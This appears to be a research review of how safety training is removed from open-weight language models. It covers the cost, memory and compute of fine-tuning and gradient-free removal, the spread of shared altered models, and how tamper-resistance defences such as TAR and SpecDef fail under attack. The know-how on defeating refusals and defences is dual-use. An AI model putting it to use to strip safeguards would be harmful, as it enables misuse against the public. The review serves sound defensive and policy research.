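
A refusal rate measures a model's willingness to comply but not the accuracy of its answers. Volkov points out that the usual score counts any attempt to comply, so a model that produced gibberish could do well on it. When Llama 3 70B was asked to reproduce copyrighted text, the test gave credit only if the text was correct, and the model scored 33% before fine-tuning and 32% after it. Its score rose above 90% in every category that rewarded an attempt. Fine-tuning had made the model more willing to comply without improving its ability to recall the text.

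Removing safety training can also reduce a model's general ability. In Volkov's tests, accuracy on GSM8K's school maths problems fell from 92% to 87% for the larger model and from 76% to 68% for the smaller one. Most other scores stayed about the same, and Volkov describes the loss of general ability as minimal. The tests were shortened versions, so a difference of a few points may be noise.

Dombrowski and colleagues found a larger loss when they looked beyond multiple-choice exams. Fine-tuning raised compliance with dangerous requests from under 5% in most of the models to as much as 95%, and scores on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects barely changed. But when the models wrote answers to harmless trivia questions and another language model graded them, the fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals. A model can evidently keep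 the knowledge that a multiple-choice exam detects but get worse at writing answers.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) reports the same kind of loss for various techniques that bypass a model's refusals. The researchers trained models to refuse harmless questions with checkable answers, such as math problems, so they could measure accuracy without having to judge dangerous answers. When they then bypassed the refusals, the models' accuracy often fell.

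Even a correct answer supplies only part of what a serious crime requires. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes wrongdoers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A compliant model may make up for some missing skill and knowledge, but it cannot supply a laboratory or a reliable group of accomplices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but that highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern.

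The loss of quality in Dombrowski and colleagues' tests shrank as the models grew, and another removal method they tried caused almost none, so an altered model need not be a poor one. They also estimated each model's dangerous ability by multiplying its compliance rate by its accuracy on the hazardous-subject exam. Accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama to 85% for the largest. At 95% compliance, the estimates are 0.52 and 0.81, compared with less than 0.05 for most of the models as released. Removing the safeguard therefore exposes more dangerous ability in a larger model.

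That estimate is crude. A model that answered every four-option question at random and complied with 95% of requests would score 0.24. The exam questions are also harmless, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure would be too high for models that are worse at answering dangerous questions.

How much a compliant model helps probably depends most on the kind of harm. Someone who wants abusive messages or false news stories needs little beyond the text, so a model that stops refusing already gives them most of what they need. Building a weapon requires accurate answers, and much of the work happens away from the computer. Cyberattacks fall in between. A model can carry out many of the steps itself, and the attacker can see whether they worked, so removing refusals matters more as models become more capable.

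There is some evidence that people want altered models for crime. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that use or recommend these models. A language model classed 411 of the applications as explicitly malicious, meant for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The other 1,232 could serve legitimate or harmful ends. Nobody checked the accuracy of the classification against human judgement. It is unknown how well the malicious programs work or how much harm they have done.

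### Paying once and sharing the result

Once someone publishes an altered model, later users avoid these costs. Volkov's adapters were smaller than 100 MB, so they would have been easy to share. Most people would not have needed to train one, because a good altered version of Llama 3 70B was public within 20 days.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of such models in cybercrime, counted 11,598 models without working refusals on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. If the work on Kimi K2.5 cost $1,500 in total, including wages at $100 an hour, that many downloads would bring the cost to about ten cents per download. The count includes older models such as GPT-J that never had refusal training, and one person can download a model many times. But even with a hundredth as many users as downloads, the cost would be about $10 per user.

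Copying also makes altered models hard to withdraw. 10a Labs identified 3,471 original altered models published between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 compressed versions that would run on ordinary computers. The compressed versions average 2.4 per original, were mostly made by people other than the original producer, and remain in place when the original is deleted. One account that had published 936 compressed versions disappeared from the site after the survey, but according to 10a Labs, further copies of its models remain available elsewhere. Repackaging is much more concentrated than production, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the compressed versions. Acting against a few such accounts would therefore affect more of the supply than acting against the same number of producers, though it would not reach copies that people had already downloaded.

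*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* found that other people had already published altered versions of nine of the ten models it studied, and cites this as a reason for releasing most of its own. It does not argue that the existing versions work equally well, and the quality of publicly shared altered models does vary. A 2025 survey by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs cites, found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests on average, well below the best results in the cost studies.

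Users who download a shared model still bear the cost of running it. This may be why small models are so common. Of the repositories that 10a Labs counted, 41% hold models with three to eight billion parameters, which fit on a consumer graphics card or a laptop. New applications built on altered models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, months before the automated removal tool appeared, and coincided with software that made the models easier to run. Many users seem to have found it harder to run an altered model than to obtain one. Commercial services are now making this easier too. One company that 10a Labs describes sells access to a model with its refusals removed for $0.20 per million input tokens, so its customers need neither the weights nor a GPU.

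## Whether gradient-free methods change who can remove safeguards

The argument that gradient-free methods let more people remove safeguards is based on memory requirements. Shang and colleagues note that zeroth-order training takes about as much memory as running the model, so anyone who can run an altered model on their own hardware also has enough memory to alter it. Full fine-tuning takes at least eight times as much memory as running the model.

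This reasoning holds for the original form of MeZO only if someone can run the model with 16-bit weights. Someone who can only just run a compressed copy would need one of the newer versions for quantised weights.

Even so, memory is only one of the things a person needs to remove safeguards. Whether the new methods change who can do so depends on how much of a barrier memory still was before them, and on who has the computing time, data and skill to use them and the means to run the modified model.

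### How much of the memory barrier was left

By 2023, the year MeZO appeared, training adapters on quantised weights already took little more memory than running the model. Lermen and colleagues' online summary of their work, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, gives the same range of 70 to 80 GB for running and for training the model with 8-bit weights. The weights alone take 70 GB at that precision, so training added at most about 10 GB.

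At 4 bits, the weights of such a model take 35 GB, and QLoRA needs about 40 GB with short texts, so a zeroth-order method would help someone with between 35 and 40 GB. Few machines fall in that range because GPU memory comes in a few fixed sizes, and someone who is a few gigabytes short can move some data to the computer's ordinary memory. The range is wider for longer texts and for 16-bit weights, where LoRA needed about 1.5 times as much memory as MeZO on average. Zhou and colleagues combined the two approaches by using their zeroth-order method to train small adapters on a quantised model.

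Someone whose machine is too small can rent a bigger one for the training, which took Volkov only 45 minutes for a 70-billion-parameter model. Renting means opening an account with a company that may keep records, so people who can't or won't do that benefit more from a method that fits on a machine they already own.

But those people can also download a model that someone else has altered. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 public derivatives of four small open-weight models on Hugging Face, and the sample that its researchers picked for closer study included some with their refusals removed.

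### Computing time

Forward-only training is slow. In Malladi and colleagues' experiments, MeZO used about 34 times as many GPU-hours as full fine-tuning with Adam when both fitted on one GPU. If the same ratio held for removing refusals, Volkov's run would take about 25 hours instead of 45 minutes and cost $85 instead of $2.50. The true ratio could be quite different, because Malladi and colleagues trained a model on specific tasks, while removing refusals changes one general behavior, and because Volkov did not use full fine-tuning with Adam.

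An extra day and $80 would deter few people who badly wanted the result, but someone who can use an adapter and backpropagation has no reason to choose the slower method.

Work on strengthening refusals offers some evidence about the speed of zeroth-order optimisation. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Aligned but Fragile* that it converges too slowly and unsteadily to replace ordinary safety training. They kept backpropagation for the main stage, then added a short zeroth-order stage to help refusals survive small disturbances such as compression. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct stored at 4 bits, the extra stage lowered the rate of harmful answers on one test from 9.0% to 6.7%. This stage used about a third as much GPU memory as the main one.

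The extra training time is also worst for the people the memory saving is supposed to help. Someone with barely enough memory to run a model usually has a slow machine too, such as the phone on which Tan and colleagues' training would take almost a week.

### Data and skill

MeZO usually trains on the same kind of examples as ordinary fine-tuning, so it does not change what data a person needs. Weakening a model's refusals already took very little data. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that ten harmful examples were enough to substantially undermine GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training. In *RefusalGuard*, a paper that proposes a defence, Asif and Amiri (2026) similarly saw refusal degrade rapidly in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, when they trained adapters on ten synthetic examples.

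Evolution strategies need scores for the model's answers instead of written examples. This could help someone who can recognise a good answer but could not write one. But a run can produce tens of thousands of answers, and a person or another model has to grade them, which is more work than collecting ten examples.

Training on scores could matter more to someone trying to teach a model a dangerous skill it lacks, since good examples of such skills are scarce. However, the scores then have to reflect whether an answer is right. A program can check whether software runs, but checking a laboratory procedure requires a laboratory. If the scores are often wrong, the model learns to produce answers that score well, even if they are incorrect.

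Skill was not much of a barrier either, at least for common models. One engineer did most of the Llama 2 work, according to the summary of it. The law firm Akerman now warns companies that anyone with the weights and a standard computer can remove safety training with minimal technical expertise. The warning is legal advice rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with 10a Labs' finding that output rose sharply after an automated tool appeared.

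Nothing suggests that gradient-free methods require less skill than fine-tuning with an adapter. The basic procedure is short and easy to program, but zeroth-order training is sensitive to its settings (doubling MeZO's step size made it diverge). Each run also takes longer, so a failed run wastes more time. Someone without the skill to use an adapter is more likely to succeed with a finished model or an automated tool than with an unfamiliar optimiser.

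*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* shows that some tampering needs no training, so the cost of fine-tuning is an upper bound on the cost of getting past a model's safeguards.

### Kimi K3 and the cost of running a very large model

For the largest open-weight models, running the model is itself the main barrier. Kimi K3 is the clearest example. Moonshot AI released its 1.56 TB of weights on 27 July 2026 (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). According to Moonshot AI's model card, K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, and its weights are already compressed to 4 bits. At exactly 4 bits each, the weights would take 1.4 TB, but according to the GPU rental company Hyperstack, the format also stores a shared exponent for each block of weights.

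Holding 1.56 TB would take 49 of Nvidia's top consumer cards, which have 32 GB each. Moonshot AI recommends systems with 64 or more AI processors in its announcement of the model, *Kimi K3* (2026), but that advice is for serving many users efficiently, and the minimum is lower. The rental marketplace Vast.ai recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 data-centre GPUs on its *Kimi K3* page, which together have about 2.3 TB of memory.

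Suitable hardware rents for about $64 an hour, or roughly $1,500 a day, according to Hyperstack. The price of one hour would buy more than four million tokens of output from Moonshot, which charges $15 per million. Running K3 privately therefore makes financial sense only for someone who keeps the hardware busy or has a strong reason to avoid Moonshot's service. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that demand exceeded even Moonshot's computing capacity, so the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model. However, Moonshot was serving a great many customers, and a private user needs only one copy.

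A zeroth-order method would be little help to someone who could afford to run K3. In the earlier 70-billion-parameter example, an adapter and its training state added about 9% to the memory needed for the 4-bit weights. The same proportion for K3 would be about 140 GB, and eight B300s would have about 740 GB left after loading the weights. Activations and the adapter's design would change the memory needed, but a machine that can run K3 comfortably probably has room to train an adapter for it.

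Someone with much less GPU memory could keep the weights in ordinary memory and send them to the GPU in pieces. A batch of training text would use nearly all of K3's experts, so almost the whole 1.56 TB would have to be transferred. At 26 GB per second, one transfer takes a minute. A zeroth-order method that loads each block once per step would spend 14 days on transfers over 20,000 steps. Backpropagation needs each block twice per step, but over the 625 steps that Malladi and colleagues used for Adam, its transfers would take 21 hours. These step counts come from much older and smaller models, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it suggests that taking fewer steps can save more transfer time than moving less data per step.

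Compressing the model further makes it cheaper for everyone to run. Vast.ai lists 1-bit and 2-bit versions of K3 that fit on a single server. At 2 bits, the weights would take up about 0.7 TB of memory, far more than a home computer has, and this much compression would probably make the model less accurate.

As released, K3 helped Callahan's government testers with cyber operations, so access to hardware, or to a company willing to host the model, matters much more for that kind of misuse than better fine-tuning methods do.

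### An experiment that made a model safer

The most direct evidence that evolution strategies can alter safety behaviour comes from an attempt to improve it. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues at Cognizant (2026) worked with VibeThinker-3B, an open-weight model with about three billion parameters that its developers had made by training Qwen2.5-3B heavily on reasoning. VibeThinker-3B gave unsafe responses to 15.4% of harmful test requests, compared with 10.5% for Qwen2.5-3B, and the researchers wanted to reverse that increase.

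Their method, ESPG, combines evolution strategies with anchored weight decay, which Schweighofer and colleagues had proposed to limit forgetting. The training set had only 30 requests, half harmful and half harmless. In each iteration, 30 randomly altered copies of the model each answered ten requests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, graded the answers, giving higher marks for refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones, and lower marks for harmful content in the visible reasoning. During training, the model received an extra instruction to behave safely, which the researchers removed for the final test.

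That test used 200 other harmful requests, with eight responses to each. The researchers compared ESPG with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, and with evolution strategies without the anchor. They also checked whether each version could still solve 200 competition mathematics problems.

| Version of VibeThinker-3B | Unsafe responses | Change in percentage points (95% interval) | Mathematics |
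|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 15.4% | – | 93.0% |
| Evolution strategies, no anchor | 13.8% | −1.7 (−3.9 to +0.4) | 91.5% |
| ESPG | 9.9% | −5.5 (−7.6 to −3.5) | 92.5% |
| GRPO | 15.2% | −0.2 (−1.9 to +1.6) | 88.0% |

ESPG removed about a third of the unsafe responses and left the model with one fewer correct answer in mathematics. Without the anchor, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison with GRPO is weaker because GRPO used 1,000 different training requests and a different number of answers, and its settings might have been less suited to the task.

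Although ESPG used only thirty requests, it generated 90,000 answers over 300 iterations. The version in the table comes from the halfway point, after 45,000 answers. Latif and colleagues estimate that the full run took 3.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, compared with 4.4 × 10¹⁷ for GRPO, which generated only 19,200 answers but also had to compute gradients. With the same number of operations, supervised fine-tuning could process about 20 million tokens of written examples. These totals exclude the grading, which Claude did on its developer's servers. Answers to harmful requests often needed two rounds of grading, one for the reasoning and one for the reply.

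In principle, ESPG needs no more GPU memory than running the model, or about 6 GB for VibeThinker's weights. The team used eight A100s with 80 GB each, so the experiment does not show how the method would perform on one small machine. They did not record how long the ESPG run took. Earlier runs of about 100 iterations had no measurable effect on the test, and the team tripled the length before it got this result. Such trial and error adds to the time and compute the method requires in practice.

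The 5.5-point improvement is uncertain for several reasons. Each method had only one training run, so luck may account for part of the difference between them. The team had checked earlier versions against the same 200 test requests, which may have influenced their choices. The same Claude model graded both the training and the test, and ESPG received about 3,000 grades for each training request, so it may partly have learned that grader's preferences. The researchers also did not independently measure whether the model now refuses more harmless requests, and they tried only one model.

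### What this implies about removing refusals

The experiment shows that evolution strategies, using only forward passes and scores, can shift a three-billion-parameter model's safety behaviour without much loss of mathematical ability. They move the weights towards whatever raises the score, and nothing in the algorithm restricts them to making models safer, so they might also be able to remove safeguards.

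The result is much weaker evidence of how easy removal would be. ESPG changed the outcome for about one response in 18, whereas published removals with ordinary fine-tuning have changed nearly all of them. VibeThinker also gave both safe and unsafe responses before training, so its altered copies earned different scores. If a model refused almost every harmful request, its copies' scores would differ much less, and such a method would have less to compare. But removal might also be easier than the restoration Latif and colleagues carried out, because refusal often weakens by accident during harmless training, while restoring it took deliberate work. The experiment cannot show which effect is larger or provide a basis for estimating the cost of removal in a model hundreds of times the size.

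As of early December 2026, no published study appears to measure the removal of safeguards with a zeroth-order method, such as MeZO or evolution strategies. One likely reason is that first-order methods already remove them cheaply, so a slower method offers little gain. The lack of a study is not evidence that zeroth-order methods would fail.

### Where gradient-free methods could matter

Gradient-free methods would most clearly help someone whose machine has only just enough memory to hold the model, who cannot rent a larger machine, and who wants to alter a model for which no altered version is available. Each condition is plausible, but few people are likely to meet all of them, and those who do still need patience. The advantage would be largest with long training texts.

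Many phones, and chips that work only with low-precision numbers, can run models but are poorly suited to backpropagation. Zhou and colleagues found that first-order training did poorly when all of its arithmetic used 4 bits, while their zeroth-order method still worked well. The models that fit on such devices are small, though, and altered versions of many small models are already public.

Because evolution strategies need little communication between machines, a group of people could also pool scattered computers to shorten the long running time. Each computer would still have to hold the whole model, so the approach suits models that fit on a good home computer far better than one as large as K3.

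Gradient-free methods could make a bigger difference to who can teach a model new skills than to who can remove its refusals. Wallace and colleagues assumed that an adversary would need large-scale reinforcement learning infrastructure to make a model more capable. Evolution strategies can train a model on the same kind of score that reinforcement learning uses, with only the hardware needed to run the model. So far researchers have shown this mainly on mathematics and puzzles, with models of modest size. The adversary would also still need reliable scores, expertise and a great deal of computing time.

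A developer might also train a model so that gradient-based fine-tuning fails or becomes very slow. If this safeguard worked against adapters but not against gradient-free methods, those methods would become worth the extra time they take.

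## How tamper-resistant training works and how well it has held

A company that sells fine-tuning can mix safety examples into a customer's data or repair the model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues point out that both methods require control over the fine-tuning, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights. The developer of an open-weight model must therefore build in any tamper resistance before release. Researchers have tried training the model against simulated attacks, changing its weights to slow later training, and leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining.

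### Practising against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They wanted safeguards to withstand an attacker who fine-tunes for 1,000 to 5,000 steps. They did not try to stop attackers with the resources for a significant share of the original pretraining, who could train a model without safeguards instead.

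TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning or refusal training, and repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
2. Measure how far the copy has regained the unwanted knowledge or behaviour.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less, while preserving performance on harmless text.
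4. Discard the copy and begin again with a new simulated attack.

The fine-tuning of the copy is called the inner loop, and the adjustment of the original weights the outer loop. The outer loop minimises

λ₁ × [average of L_TR(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks] + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

where attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is low when the attacked copy still fails at the dangerous task. L_retain is the model's ordinary loss on harmless text plus a penalty, ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖², for any drift of its internal activity h away from that of the starting model. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between resistance and ability.

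TAR approximates the outer-loop gradient by treating the simulated attack as a fixed shift in the weights. If the attack moves a weight from 1.0 to 1.3, TAR computes the gradient of L_TR at 1.3 and applies the resulting change to the original 1.0. An exact gradient would have to track how each original weight influenced all 64 steps of the attack.

The choice of L_TR made a large difference. For dangerous knowledge, TAR maximises the entropy of the attacked copy's predictions, which is highest when the copy spreads its probability evenly over all possible tokens. This eventually hindered the simulated attacker at every step. Earlier work had instead maximised the attacker's loss, but models trained that way learned to make the loss explode in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered.

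Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked the resulting model in 28 ways, mostly for 1,000 steps and sometimes for 5,000. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on which random guessing scores 25%. The questions cover expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber threats but are not hazardous themselves.

| Subject | Version | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack, average | MMLU, unrelated subjects |
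|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | No defence | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| Biology | TAR | 24.0% | 31.3% | 54.9% |
| Chemistry | No defence | 47.8% | 47.8% | 68.2% |
| Chemistry | TAR | 29.2% | 27.6% | 57.9% |
| Cybersecurity | No defence | 46.4% | 46.4% | 68.2% |
| Cybersecurity | TAR | 26.3% | 29.5% | 55.8% |

Four unlearning methods without TAR's extra training scored between 57% and 60% in biology after the same attacks. TAR's resistance lasted well beyond the 64 attack steps used in its training. In one attack of 1,000 steps, the loss never fell below 7, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 0.0009.

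However, TAR lowered the model's scores on unrelated MMLU subjects by 10 to 12 points. It was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting knowledge. After five fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful test prompts on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Its conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of ten.

TAR also failed against both attacks that trained adapters. Tamirisa and colleagues reported this themselves and expected later work to fix it easily. But a defence that stops full fine-tuning but not adapter training mainly stops the more expensive method.

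### TamperBench

Developers choose how to test their own defences, and different teams have used different attacks, models and measures. With TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues ran the same tests on 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had published with defences such as TAR built in.

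Hossain and colleagues tested nine threats. Two represent accidents and use harmless fine-tuning, one with adapters and one without. Six use deliberately harmful fine-tuning, and one alters the model's internal activity while it runs. An automatic search tried 40 settings for each combination of model and threat, for a total of about 7,560 attempts. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for answers that comply and are specific and convincing. For each combination, they kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10% of its original value.

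All 21 models reached a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74. Undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. Across the models, harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it updated all the weights and 0.81 when it used adapters, so the method that needs less memory was almost as effective. The most effective attack, a variant of harmful fine-tuning, averaged 0.84.

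A search over 40 settings need not cost much. At Volkov's price for Llama 3 8B, 40 runs would cost under $20.

When the search maximised harmfulness with no limit on lost ability, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Hossain and colleagues measured ability only with MMLU-Pro in the main experiments, but when that score fell by at least 10%, scores on their tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases.

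The published defences helped little. CRL lowered average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but made no difference under deliberate attack. TAR lowered worst-case harmfulness by 0.12, the largest improvement among the five defences. But before any tampering, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Eight percentage points of that loss came from ignoring the required answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. Since the harmfulness score is higher for specific and convincing answers, some of TAR's apparent resistance may be due to the model's weaker writing.

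Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three eight-billion-parameter models. Two of the defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, but average harmfulness under attack was still at least 0.70. Four others left harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. TAR reduced harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

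Some of these defences were designed for weaker attacks, so Hossain and colleagues also tried a mild one, with at most 64 training steps on mostly harmless data. Careful tuning of the defence helped in this setting. Booster, which had failed against the full attack, cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, though only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama base model. Such defences could therefore help against accidents, such as a company fine-tuning on a dataset that happens to contain a few harmful examples.

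TamperBench provides less evidence about very large models. In preliminary runs with adapters, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, both higher than the eight-billion-parameter models in their families. The main experiments also concern refusal, so they do not show how well a model resists learning a subject its developer kept from it.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) reached a similar conclusion about TAR in a smaller study, *TAMPERTEST*. They fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps on hazard-related material and tested them every 100 steps. Each time, they multiplied the error rate on WMDP's biology questions by average accuracy on three general tests, so a model needed both safety and ability to score well. TAR scored lowest, at 0.145, which is below the roughly 0.19 (0.75 × 0.25) that a model would get by guessing at random on four-option questions.

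The best defended model in that study scored 0.321, and an undefended Llama of the same size scored 0.316, a negligible difference with 100 questions per test. Small models without any special defence got the two highest scores.

Newer versions of simulated-attack training may do better. TAR's 750 outer steps require up to 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning, even with only one attack per outer step. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal) replaces that fine-tuning with a second network that takes the model's internal activity as input and directly produces a harmful adapter. The two networks train in turns, so the simulated attacker improves along with the defence.

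Sanyal and colleagues trained the model for general ability separately, with the harmful adapter removed, and report a loss of ability below 0.5%. They also report that AntiDote was up to 27.4% more robust than earlier defences against 52 attacks, using models of up to 27 billion parameters. These are the developers' own results, and TamperBench did not include AntiDote. TAR's results looked much better before other teams tested it.

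### Thousands of steps or several hundred

In a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, Casper and colleagues noted that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones last several hundred steps.

Part of the explanation is that a number of steps means little without the size of each step. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, retested ten earlier defences with five step sizes. They counted the steps until accuracy on WMDP's biology questions passed 60%:

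| Relative step size | 1 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU, an unlearning method | not reached by 510 | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| TAR | not reached by 510 | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |

Both defences appear to hold when the attacker uses the smallest step sizes. With larger step sizes, an attacker gets past TAR in about a hundred steps or fewer. The attack at these sizes still took three to seven times as long as on the undefended model, though some of this difference reflects a lower starting accuracy. At this scale, the delay amounts to minutes of computing.

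### Slowing training by raising the curvature of the loss

The largest usable step depends on the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and the loss is

L = ½(10,000a² + b²)

The slope is 10,000a in the first direction and b in the second. A gradient step of size η therefore multiplies a by (1 − 10,000η) and b by (1 − η). If η is above 0.0002, the first factor is below −1, so a flips sign and grows at every step until training breaks down. The sharply curved direction thus limits the step size for all the others, which slows progress in them. At a safe η of 0.0001, b shrinks by only 0.01% per step and takes about 6,900 steps to halve. If the curvature in the direction of a were 1 instead of 10,000, η could be 0.5 and b would halve in one step.

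Standard results in optimisation express this as a number of steps. Let ℓ be the sharpest curvature and D the distance from the starting weights to the ones the training is looking for. Plain gradient descent is guaranteed to bring the length of the gradient below a target ε within about

k = (ℓD/ε)²

steps. For a bowl-shaped loss, the best possible first-order method is guaranteed to come within ε of the lowest loss after about

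k = √(2ℓD²/ε) − 1

steps. Raising ℓ by a factor of 10,000 multiplies the first figure by 100 million and the second by roughly 100. These formulas give a number of steps that is always enough, so a particular run may need fewer.

Rosati and colleagues used this reasoning to work out what a defender could change, and settled on the curvature because the two alternatives are difficult. Increasing D is hard because a pretrained model already starts close to good weights for most tasks, and attempts to do so have not worked. A defender could also look for a region of poor weights from which training cannot escape, but such regions are rare in deep networks and hard to find.

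The SpecDef defence relies on the fact that many different sets of weights compute the same function but give the loss different curvature. It replaces the model's weights with a set that gives the same outputs but extremely high curvature, which takes under 15 seconds for a 20-billion-parameter model. Anyone who then fine-tunes the model has to choose between steps so large that training breaks down and steps so small that rounding erases them.

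In experiments on a Llama-3.1-8B model that had unlearned hazardous biology, a strong enough version of SpecDef made training break down at all five step sizes, and accuracy on the biology questions stayed around 20%. The defence also held on OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model when the attacker trained adapters. Optimisers designed to cope with high curvature failed against the strongest versions too, but they still rely on gradients, so the result does not show how gradient-free methods would perform. Weaker versions of SpecDef could instead make training faster.

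SpecDef changed the released model's scores on four general benchmarks by at most one point. But it also blocks harmless fine-tuning, so a company could not adapt the model to its own customer letters, for example. The ability to adapt a model is one of the main reasons to use open weights, and benchmark scores do not measure its loss. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later versions might slow training only on chosen kinds of data.

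### The limit theorem

Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence, from security, where somebody is. SpecDef can help with safety, for example by making it harder to weaken refusals accidentally, but they prove that defences of this kind have a fundamental limit when used for security.

Their argument has two parts. They show that, under standard assumptions about a network's inputs and components, a defender can raise the curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices. The relevant property of a matrix is the most that it can stretch an input. They then prove that if the defence has raised the largest such stretch in the network to M, an attacker with enough knowledge can reduce it to

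M^(1/k)

by making the model about k times as large. If M is one million, a model twice as large brings it down to 1,000, and one three times as large brings it down to 100. A defender who raises M to a trillion only forces the attacker to use a model six times as large to get back to 100. The defender has to multiply M, while the attacker's cost grows in proportion to model size.

Rosati and colleagues tested the theorem on a small model, SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, with all its layers defended. Restoring normal training took about four times as many parameters as the defended model had. It took six times as many when the defence was ten times stronger, and ten times as many when it was a hundred times stronger. In the last case, memory use grew from 1.63 GB to 9.30 GB, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

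Those requirements are trivial for a model of that size, since 9.30 GB fits on an ordinary consumer graphics card. They could matter more for a larger model. Someone who can barely fit a 70-billion-parameter model in memory would have trouble with one several times as large, while a company or a government would not. Rosati and colleagues expect the defence to deter attackers with little skill or money but not a state that wants to develop weapons.

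The theorem concerns defences that slow the convergence of training. It does not rule out other approaches, and Rosati and colleagues suggest exploring encryption and hardware that checks what software it runs. Both would change what it means to publish a model's weights.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

When a developer filters a subject out of the pretraining data, an attacker has to teach the model that subject rather than remove a safeguard. In an article for EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, O'Brien and colleagues argue that suppressing knowledge after training is a plausible approach only when users reach the model through an interface that the developer monitors.

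*Deep Ignorance* filtered its training data in two stages. Software first searched every document for a list of terms related to biological threats. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. A small language model, trained on documents labelled by experts and by another model, then classified the rest. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation for training and took about a day and a half on 80 H100s. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the search had flagged, more than 8% of the total.

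O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. However, they deliberately erred toward removing too much, and a word search cannot distinguish a dangerous document from a public-health leaflet. The model might therefore be worse at legitimate biology, which tests of unrelated subjects would not detect.

The filtered models held up much better than models with circuit breaking, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions at first, but it quickly failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless encyclopedia articles. The same training had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology. Combining the two methods stopped the models from using hazardous information placed in the prompt, which filtering alone cannot do.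 No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied documents in the prompt.

Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge, so it can't replace durable refusals. O'Brien and colleagues found that another team's models, trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, were not consistently harder to tamper with than unfiltered ones. They suggest that a fact about a pathogen comes from a small set of documents, whereas a willingness to insult people or comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise knowledge.

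Overcoming the resistance to 10,000 steps takes little computing. Training 6.9 billion parameters on 300 million tokens takes about 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million, or 1.2 × 10¹⁹, operations. One A100 running at 40% of its top speed would need about 28 hours, which would cost roughly $92 at the rental rate implied by Volkov's figures. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more.

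Some researchers think that data may be the real obstacle. The WMDP questions and related document collections cost more than $200,000 to create, and genuinely dangerous material could be harder to gather. It is unknown how good the data must be for such training to work. If this argument is right, filtering protects a model mainly against people who lack expert knowledge.

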